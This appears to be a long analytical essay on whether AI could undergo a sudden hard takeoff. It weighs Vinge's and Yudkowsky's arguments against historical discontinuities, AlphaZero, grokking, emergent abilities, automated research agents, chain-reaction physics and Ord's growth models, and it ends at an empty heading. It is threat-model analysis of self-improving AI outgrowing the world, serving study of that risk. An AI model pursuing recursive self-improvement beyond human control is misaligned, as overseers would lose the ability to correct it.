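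When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky mostly accepted that a slightly worse version would exist, but denied that it would matter. An earlier system might have 19 of the 20 necessary insights but less than 95 per cent of the later system's ability, and less than 10 per cent of its effect on the world. This is again the difference between a product and a sum. If the twentieth factor is 0.01 and the others are all 1, the product is 1 per cent of its full value, while the sum is 95 per cent. The slightly worse version might also come only hours earlier. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did.

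His second reason why weaker systems might change little is that regulation and slow institutions stop people from using them. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when trials and approval take most of the time. This helps explain why the world might look ordinary shortly before a takeoff, but it counts against Vinge's timescale of hours. If institutions hold up the use of a good AI system for years, only a system that can bypass them entirely could transform the world within hours.

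Christiano's strongest argument is probably that developers can often make up for a weak part by spending more on a strong one. In the hardware example, the poor method scored 0.1, so a company could reach human level with it by buying ten times as much hardware, before anyone found a better method. A commenter under Byrnes's post similarly expects somebody to automate much of AI research by using an early version of a method on a far larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can use that method to train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A sudden jump therefore needs a missing part that nothing else can replace.

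Byrnes answers that something would have to hold progress back between the first impressive system and superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think what it would be. The commenter suggests that the first versions might need a thousand times as much computing as the brain, and that researchers would have to remove that inefficiency step by step. A simple method can also take a long time to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but people needed many years to work out what it would contain.

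Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about self-improving AI. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so people will see the acceleration build. Yudkowsky replies that "before" could mean a month or an hour, and that a feedback process behaves very differently above a threshold than below it. If each round of improvement yields 0.999 times as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 1,000 times the first round's gain, but if each yields 1.001 times as much, the total grows without limit.

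He is right about the long run, but crossing such a threshold doesn't have to look sudden. After 1,000 rounds, the total gains in the two cases are about 630 and 1,720 times the first gain, less than a threefold difference. One experiment could make an obvious difference within hours only if it pushed the ratio well above 1 or if the rounds were extremely short.

### What the success of large models tells us

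LLMs learn by predicting text, and developers have improved them largely through bigger models, more text and more computing power. In the discussion that Alexander reports, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict a standard collection of text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from this score when a model would become useful. A small improvement in prediction might separate a toy from a working tool, just as two low scores in the product column might both look like zero.

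Christiano was willing to predict gradual change in practical measures too, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does. He also expected fewer sudden leaps once AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, because somebody would pay for the steps in between. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on it. If Christiano is right, a jump like Vinge's is more likely to come from a neglected method, as Byrnes expects, than from the kind of AI that is already heavily funded.

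The success of LLMs counts against Hanson's idea that intelligence needs a separate tool for each job, because the same basic method now writes essays, translates and programs. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had refuted Hanson. But LLMs also count against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden jump, because they arrived in a series of weaker versions that people found useful and paid for, as Christiano would expect. A simple, general method can still improve in steps, so evidence that intelligence has a simple core is not necessarily evidence for a sudden jump.

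Yudkowsky conceded that LLM-style training follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, but he thought it mostly memorized shallow patterns and that researchers could still come across something deeper. Byrnes similarly argues that LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, which brings quick progress up to the level of what people already know. A brain-like method would have to improve without that help. It would attract little attention until it could do things that LLMs can't, and by then, he thinks, it would be almost finished.

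This makes his scenario hard to test in advance, because the new method would seem unimportant until shortly before the end. He compares LLMs to older Go programs, and the new method to AlphaGo, the program that overtook them. The commenter pointed out that, on this comparison, LLMs should already be doing a large share of human work when the new method arrives. That is a problem for his scenario, because the better LLMs become, the less of the distance to superintelligence is left for one later experiment to cover.

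Steady progress so far is weaker evidence against a jump than it looks. As Alexander puts it, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until people suddenly die, so their predictions agree until very late. Researchers could learn more by taking a working system, deliberately getting one setting wrong at a time, and measuring how much ability remains. If most faults reduce ability only slightly, the settings' contributions roughly add up, and a project with one wrong setting should already have impressive results. If any one of several faults ruins the system, a project could look like a failure when it is one correction away from success.

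Byrnes's view would also become much more plausible if a method known only for toy demonstrations overtook the best LLMs within a few weeks, on a handful of chips. It would become less plausible if promising new methods kept starting out weak, and companies then combined them with LLMs and spent years improving them.

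## Have deliberate searches produced sudden jumps before?

In the 1980s J. Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller, physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, did research much like the kind Vinge described. They had a general idea of which materials might conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and they made dozens of compounds before finding one that did. A year later, a team following up their work had nearly quadrupled the old temperature record.

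### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, which physicists measure in kelvins (K) above absolute zero. The first known superconductor, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 K. By 1973 the record had risen only to 23.3 K, and it stayed there for more than a decade. In *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, Riordon quotes the physicist Paul Chu as saying that most of the field thought anything above 30 K was impossible.

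Conventional theory attributes superconductivity to an interaction between electrons and the vibrations of the atoms around them. A stronger interaction should allow superconductivity at higher temperatures, but if it becomes too strong, the electrons get stuck and the material turns into an insulator. Bednorz and Müller (1987) explain in *Perovskite-Type Oxides* that they were looking for materials where the interaction was strong but the electrons could still move. They knew that certain ions of nickel, iron and copper distort the arrangement of oxygen atoms around them, which chemists call the Jahn-Teller effect. An electron that carries such a distortion with it should interact very strongly with the material. This narrowed the search to a few families of metal oxides, but it didn't tell them how to make a superconductor or at what temperature it would work.

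Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began their search for a superconductor in 1983 with an oxide of lanthanum and nickel. It conducted worse when they replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, or the lanthanum with yttrium. When they added some copper, it remained a metal but did not become a superconductor. By 1985 they were wondering whether the superconductor they were looking for existed. According to the University of Zurich's *New Direction in Sicily*, the whole search took three years and involved 80 compounds.

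Late that year Bednorz read a paper by French chemists who were interested in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper as a catalyst. He made a series of samples within a day, but left them unmeasured while the laboratory prepared for a visit from IBM's director of research and he took a long holiday. In mid-January 1986 he cooled one, and its resistance fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by varying the composition and the heating.

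So far this fits Vinge's picture quite well. Years of failures had given little sign that success was near, and the decisive sample took a day to make. The French chemists had even been working with the right family of materials. Chu told Garisto (*April 1986*, 2023) that they had cooled their compound only to 77 K, which was too warm for it to superconduct.

But other researchers made the biggest jump. Chu's group in Houston found that squeezing the new material raised its transition temperature to almost 50 K. This suggested using smaller atoms, which would have a similar effect. In late January 1987 Chu's collaborators at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, Maw-Kuen Wu and his students Jim Ashburn and T. J. Torng, tried yttrium in place of lanthanum and got a superconductor at about 93 K. Their equipment was poorly suited to measuring such a high temperature, so they confirmed the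 result by cooling the sample with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* converts both jumps into years of earlier progress. Before 1986, the record had risen by about 0.41 K a year. The yttrium compound raised the previous year's record of 35 K by 58 K, an increase that would have taken 141 years at the old rate. It took one year, so the discontinuity is 140 years. Bednorz and Müller's 1986 discovery was a discontinuity of only 26 years. It mattered mainly because it showed others where to look, whereas Vinge's scenario requires the first success to be enormous by itself.

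The case also shows how one choice of ingredient can matter only when another is right. Bednorz and Müller had tried replacing lanthanum with yttrium in their nickel oxide, without success. Much the same substitution in a copper oxide later produced the largest jump in the field's history. The comparison isn't perfect, because the yttrium-copper material turned out to be a new compound with its own structure, but a researcher who had ruled out yttrium after the first attempt would have missed it.

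Nobody could keep the lead for long. According to a Nobel Prize press release, hundreds of laboratories were soon working on similar materials. Bednorz and Müller recalled that the groups repeating the yttrium experiments took only a few days to isolate the new compound. Garisto reproduces a recipe that works in a pottery kiln, and by 1988 schools could buy a kit with a superconducting pellet for $25. If competitors can copy a method from a short description, its inventors have little chance to pull ahead of the world unless they gain what they need before anyone else hears of it.

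The effect on the world was much slower. The 1986 paper received no citations that year and more than 1,000 the next, and its authors had a Nobel Prize 19 months after submitting it. But the technological revolution that many people predicted had not come by the time Müller died in 2023. Engineers need more from a wire than a high transition temperature. Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7*, note renewed interest in these materials for powerful magnets, some forty years after the discovery.

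The fast rise in record temperatures did not last either. By 1993 physicists had reached about 133 K at ordinary pressure, and that record stood for over thirty years. Viktor Holm reports that Chu raised it to 151 K in March 2026. If so, the record has risen by an average of about 0.55 K a year since 1993, close to the rate before the breakthrough.

### How common are large jumps?

One striking case is weak evidence of how often sudden jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions to list inventions that might have caused a jump. For each invention, they chose measures with usable historical data, such as the length of the longest bridge span. They then estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually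 as a straight line or an exponential curve, and compared each new data point with that trend.

They recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". A jump was "robust" if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend. Robustness was a matter of judgement, and requiring it removed most of the apparent jumps. Of 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

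| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | size of ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
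| George Washington Bridge | longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of crossing with a military load | about 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | transition temperature | 140 |

People worked deliberately towards nearly all of these jumps, but few were searches in Vinge's sense. The designers of a bridge, for example, know its length before anyone pours concrete. Besides the superconductor, the telegraph cables come closest, because their promoters failed several times before one worked. A cable that stops a mile short of the coast carries no messages, so the last mile appears to produce the whole jump, but anyone who watched the ships at work would have understood the result.

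A jump can appear on one measure while the underlying progress is gradual. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909 could sail, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and when their range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed for the crossing, 16 years of improvement in speed showed up in the transatlantic speed record all at once. The first crossing was around four times as fast as the fastest liner.

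Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this. A takeoff could likewise seem to lack "obvious precursors" only because people were watching the wrong measure, such as the number of jobs that AI can do entirely alone.

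About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one large, robust jump, and there was roughly one such jump per thousand years of trend. Neither figure is the probability that AI will make one. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar technologies. But some of the records they used were short, which could have hidden jumps and lowered the count.

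The count depends heavily on how one extrapolates the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But the tonnage of British warships had been rising along a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Its owners could never fill its holds, and decades passed before anyone built a larger one. The ten events are also not independent evidence, since four of them come from three closely related measures of how fast something could cross the Atlantic.

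*A prior for technological discontinuities* examines a broader set of 50 technologies and finds a "big" discontinuity in 12 of them. If a third of those survived closer examination, 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent, would have large and robust jumps. One person who replied to this estimate found it reasonable but possibly too high. The difference between 8 and 32 per cent suggests how much the selection of technologies matters. One could use figures like these to reject the claim that large jumps never happen, or the claim that they are normal, but one could hardly use them to choose between a 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a large jump in AI.

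A large jump in a measurement can also be unimportant. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month, and a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Some important advances produced little or no jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to adopt such networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which covered a very short period. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

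Grace noticed a more worrying pattern. The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress, at least for a while. With superconductors, the fast progress lasted about six years.

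### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best evidence that a machine can go from beginner to far beyond any human in hours comes from board games. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both versions first learned from records of human games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules.

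Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these numbers to simulate 1,600 continuations. It usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays whole games against itself with the moves the search recommends.
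4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the loop repeats.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction. The second term is small when the network's move probabilities, p, agree with the search's probabilities, π. The last term discourages very large weights, θ, so that the network doesn't simply memorize.

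The program began with random moves. After 3 hours it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. At 72 hours, after 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

AlphaZero, a more general program, was faster still. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost no adjustment for each game, and reported the results in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It overtook the leading shogi program, Elmo, in under 2 hours, the chess program Stockfish in 4, and the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo in 8. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

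These are rises in capability from well below human level to well above it within hours, but they depended on a great deal of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so one chip would have needed more than two years to play the same games. DeepMind could divide the work because games played at the same time don't depend on each other. Research in which every experiment depends on the last is harder to speed up this way.

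The games also gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator, because chess is exactly the same inside a computer as outside it, and the winner is known as soon as a game ends. Vinge's analogy between imagination and natural selection works best when such a simulator exists, but there is none for a new drug or a new political strategy.

AlphaGo Zero's learning curve rose smoothly, and the program followed a series of useful, slightly weaker systems rather than a series of failures. One of them, AlphaGo Master, used largely the same method with some human data and beat top professionals 60 to 0 in January 2017. AlphaZero's four hours of training followed more than two years of work on AlphaGo, which itself drew on decades of research on neural networks and game-playing programs. The training loop made the program better at Go, which in turn gave it better practice games. But the loop never improved the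 learning method itself, so it was not the intelligence explosion that Good described.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested which changes to the network had mattered. A newer kind of network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess, and merging AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added around 600 more. The two changes look equally valuable on that scale, but a 600-point lead over the old design means winning about 97 per cent of games against it, and a 1,200-point lead means winning 99.9 per cent. Someone counting wins would therefore think that whichever change came first was the breakthrough and that the other hardly mattered.

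Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialized components from many companies to matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious threat to professionals to playing far better than any human, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen such speed and had lost money betting against it.

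Hanson replied that the argument had always been about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy, not about single games. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but saw no reason to think it was the last one anyone would need. Most real software combines tools in complicated ways, and he expected the mass of detail in those combinations to matter more than the basic design.

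Yudkowsky clearly had the stronger argument about speed. Human players needed centuries to develop knowledge that a program surpassed in days, so the pace of human learning doesn't limit how fast machines can learn. He recognized that Go is a closed system, and suggested that Hanson could still claim that some facts about the real world are very hard to learn, however fast one thinks. That seems to me the right place to look for their disagreement, because no amount of playing against itself would have taught AlphaZero any chemistry.

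### Grokking

Some neural networks appear to fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed, with no change to their settings. For *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They showed a network part of a table and tested it on the rest. In their best-known example, the network memorized the part it saw within 1,000 training steps. It did little better than guessing on the rest for about 100,000 steps, then improved until it got almost everything right near a million steps.

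This looks very abrupt on the usual graph because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 100,000 steps to a million is only as wide as the stretch from 10 to 100. The improvement actually took up a large part of the run.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network that had learned to add in this way. The network used sines and cosines to turn addition into rotation around a circle. The parts of this method developed gradually while the test score was still poor. The score rose steeply only later, as training removed the memorized answers that had been interfering. Someone who knew which parts to measure could have predicted the rise.

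Such transitions seem to be more spread out in larger models. *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports that a language model with 7 billion weights moved from memorizing to generalizing at different times for different groups of data. Many small transitions at different times add up to fairly smooth improvement overall. For a whole system to become superintelligent by grokking, many abilities would have to emerge together, or all depend on one that emerges late.

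### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

A similar dispute concerns jumps between smaller and larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, while the larger ones did far better.

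Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only perfect answers count as correct, the model will pass with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect ten-symbol answer |
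|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, but the right column stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the apparent jumps turned into smooth curves. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

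This shows that a score can jump without a sudden change inside the model. Some jumps can still be harmful, because real tasks often require every part to be right too. A computer program with one wrong symbol in ten may not run, and one failed step can ruin a long plan. If a task requires a hundred correct steps in a row, smooth improvement in each step can still produce a sudden change in whether a system can complete it. Tracking smooth improvement on a score that gives partial credit does give researchers a way to anticipate that change.

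Scoring does not explain every apparent jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores.

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation more directly relevant to Vinge's last failed experiment. They trained many copies of small models with the same settings but different random starting points. On some tasks, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size. Researchers who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden breakthrough,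 at a size that depended partly on luck.

If that applies to large systems, a group could repeat a failed experiment and have it work with only the random numbers changed. This is about as close as machine learning has come to one experiment finally succeeding. However, the skills were narrow, and a successful copy was good at the task but not enormously better than everything before it.

### When AI agents run the experiments

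Since 2025 researchers have been able to hand the search itself to an AI system. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind system of the same name in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. This is very nearly a machine for exploring a parameter space, but it can rewrite the program as well as adjust its settings.

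DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and found a better one in about 20 per cent. One of its best-known results was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent because that calculation was a small part of the work.

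Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reported a simpler experiment in March 2026. He left an AI agent running for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes, about one every four minutes, and about 20 of them helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11 per cent. If the 20 changes had contributed equally, each would have cut the time by about 0.6 per cent.

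Karpathy found that the improvements added up and carried over to a larger model. This is the decathlon pattern of many small gains that hardly depend on one another. He had already tuned the system by hand, so the agent was refining a design that worked, where one would expect small gains. Vinge's group, by contrast, is exploring a theory that has not yet produced a working system. A fairer test would give agents a promising but so far unsuccessful method, such as one of the brain-like approaches Byrnes has in mind, and record whether their results improve gradually or stay near zero until one run succeeds.

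## Why compare the transition to an explosion?

I. J. Good called his feedback process an "intelligence explosion" because each machine leads to a better one, much as each splitting atom in a bomb sets off others. In his 2005 talk, Vinge used the same comparison to describe what a hard takeoff would be like for the people caught in it. He said it would begin so abruptly that it would resemble a natural disaster, or a literal explosion, more than a social or technological change. Its warning signs would be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and it might well be beyond any rational planning.

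Either comparison can be right without the other. A savings account that pays 2 per cent a year grows through feedback, because the interest earns interest, but the balance takes 35 years to double. An earthquake involves no self-improvement, but it is abrupt, because rocks strain against each other for many years and then slip within seconds or minutes. Evidence that AI can help to improve AI therefore supports Good's comparison but only weakly supports Vinge's. To infer an abrupt change from feedback, we also need to know how long each round of improvement takes.

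### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. The generation time is the average time between one split and the next.

If 1,000 atoms split in one generation, about 1,000k split in the next and 1,000k² in the one after. With k at 0.9, the numbers fall to 900, 810 and 729. With k at 1.1, they rise to 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331. The reaction has doubled after n generations if kⁿ = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln k. When k is only slightly above 1, ln k is almost the same as k − 1, which gives

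doubling time ≈ generation time × ln 2 / (k − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It was a pile of graphite and uranium, with cadmium rods and strips that absorbed neutrons to hold the reaction back. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the American bomb project, gives k as about 1.0006 with all the absorbers removed. At that value the reaction takes about 1,155 generations (0.693 / 0.0006) to double. Yudkowsky reports that it doubled every two minutes, so the generation time must have been about 0.1 seconds.

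Most neutrons take much less than the average of 0.1 seconds. The average is that long because about 0.6 per cent of them emerge late, when fragments of the split atoms decay further. These few must take roughly 17 seconds each to raise the average that much. They determine how fast the reaction grows because it could not keep going without them. With only the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out.

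If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, each generation in graphite would probably have taken about a thousandth of a second, giving a doubling time of just over one second. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second, which implies a generation time nearer 0.0001 seconds. On either figure, the reaction would have grown at least a hundred times as fast as it did, with the same multiplication factor. The speed of a process that feeds on itself therefore depends on how long each generation takes, as well as on the multiplication factor.

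At the other extreme, Smyth describes a reaction that took about four hours to double when one rod was only a centimetre beyond the critical position. By the formula, k was about five millionths above 1.

Accounts differ on how long the first run lasted. According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, the group watched for 28 minutes, until 3:53 p.m., but the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) says Fermi stopped it after less than 5 minutes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) moves the official start from 3:25 to 3:36, which would leave 17 minutes if the finishing time is right. If the reaction doubled every two minutes, it would grow about 16,000 times in 28 minutes but less than six times in 5 minutes. Either way, the output was tiny, reaching a maximum of about half a watt that day, according to Smyth.

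### What Yudkowsky took from the pile

Yudkowsky brought the reactor into his debate with Hanson in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) to argue that a process that keeps repeating the same step can still change its behaviour abruptly. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Each time his group pulled the rod out a little further, the radiation rose and levelled off, until one last pull of twelve inches made it climb without levelling off. A k of 1.0006 is only about an eighth of one per cent higher than a k of 0.9994, but someone who had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster.

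In 2013 Yudkowsky used the pile to set out three possible futures for an AI that invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the process stalls.
- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part.
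- With prompt k well above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". A system rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and can use each gain at once to make the next.

A takeoff within hours would have to resemble a prompt chain reaction, in which the quick steps are enough to sustain the loop by themselves. An AI that can't keep improving without chips from a new factory is like a pile that depends on its delayed neutrons. Even if it can do nearly all the work of each improvement in minutes, it still has to wait for the factory.

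Yudkowsky didn't intend the nuclear pile as an argument by analogy. He pointed out in 2008 that AI would not behave just like uranium, because a neutron can do the same thing to one atom after another, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. He still thought one might ignore the details and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

A commenter under the 2008 post doubted that the story helped Yudkowsky against Hanson, because Fermi had used a precise model to predict a surprising event, and Hanson was the one claiming to have a well-established theory. Another replied that Hanson's theory was nothing like Fermi's, since it was only a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no model that would produce numbers either. That seems fair to me. Fermi's pile shows that feedback processes can have sharp thresholds,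 which Hanson didn't need to deny, but it doesn't show whether AI research has one.

### When the product improves the process

The neutrons in the pile did not change k. Fermi's group did that from outside, by adding bricks and moving rods. In Good's explosion, what the loop produces also improves the loop, so each round can be faster or more productive than the last. Many writers describe this with the equation

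dA/dt = cA^p

where A is the level of capability on some scale, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, c is a constant, and p determines how strongly the present level affects the growth. If p is 0, the level makes no difference and A grows in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as in the pile. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last by a fixed ratio, and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote, a date by which A would be infinite.

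The table starts A at 1 and sets c so that it initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

| Time | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 1.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 years | 11 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

After six months the four curves are still fairly close together, and a rough measurement might not separate them.

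In some economic models, p depends on effects that researchers can try to measure. In one version, from Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in one another's way. The faster new ideas become harder to find, the larger β is. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that this would strictly be an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence, though a real system could improve both.

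Sandberg says that a vertical asymptote in a model usually indicates that some other process takes over before the asymptote is reached. He notes that several writers fitted world population to a curve of this kind, and that actual population stopped following it around 1970. But he criticizes economists who rule out such equations just because infinite knowledge is impossible. A model can be accurate for years before it fails near the asymptote.

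### Ord's objection to the asymptote

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but with AI they could last months or years.

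If p = 2, for example, each generation adds A² to the current level, A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Growth keeps getting faster, but the level is finite at every step. The continuous equation with the same numbers would reach infinity by the end of the first generation, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

Ord proves that growth by steps can reach a vertical asymptote only if the total grows without limit and infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The second condition is much harder to meet, because the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If it has any minimum above zero, however small, there is no asymptote, no matter how large the improvements are. If it does shrink fast enough, adding the same amount each generation is sufficient to produce an asymptote.

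Some processes, such as the series 1, 2, 6, 42, therefore fall between ordinary exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Their growth rate keeps rising forever, but they don't reach infinity on any date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would be about 310 times as high, with no asymptote ahead. This kind of growth is a narrow borderline case in the continuous equations, where it takes something like dA/dt = A log A to produce it, but when growth comes in steps, we should normally expect it from a loop with increasing returns.

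Whether a takeoff can happen within hours depends on how many generations fit into the time available, not on whether A goes to infinity. Suppose superintelligence requires a thousandfold rise in A, a number chosen only for illustration. With generations of one hour, 100 fit into Vinge's 100 hours, and each has to raise A by about 7 per cent. With generations of ten hours, each has to double A. With generations of one day, only four are complete by the deadline, and each has to multiply A by 5.6. If a generation takes a week, the feedback contributes nothing by the deadline, so the whole rise has to come from the system that the researchers built.

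Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Designing a better training method takes months. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and instructions, within seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same.

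He therefore considers it plausible that progress is exponential while people do the research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would be exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off. How close this comes to Vinge's scenario depends on that minimum and on how long the generation time takes to reach it.

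### The last 100 hours

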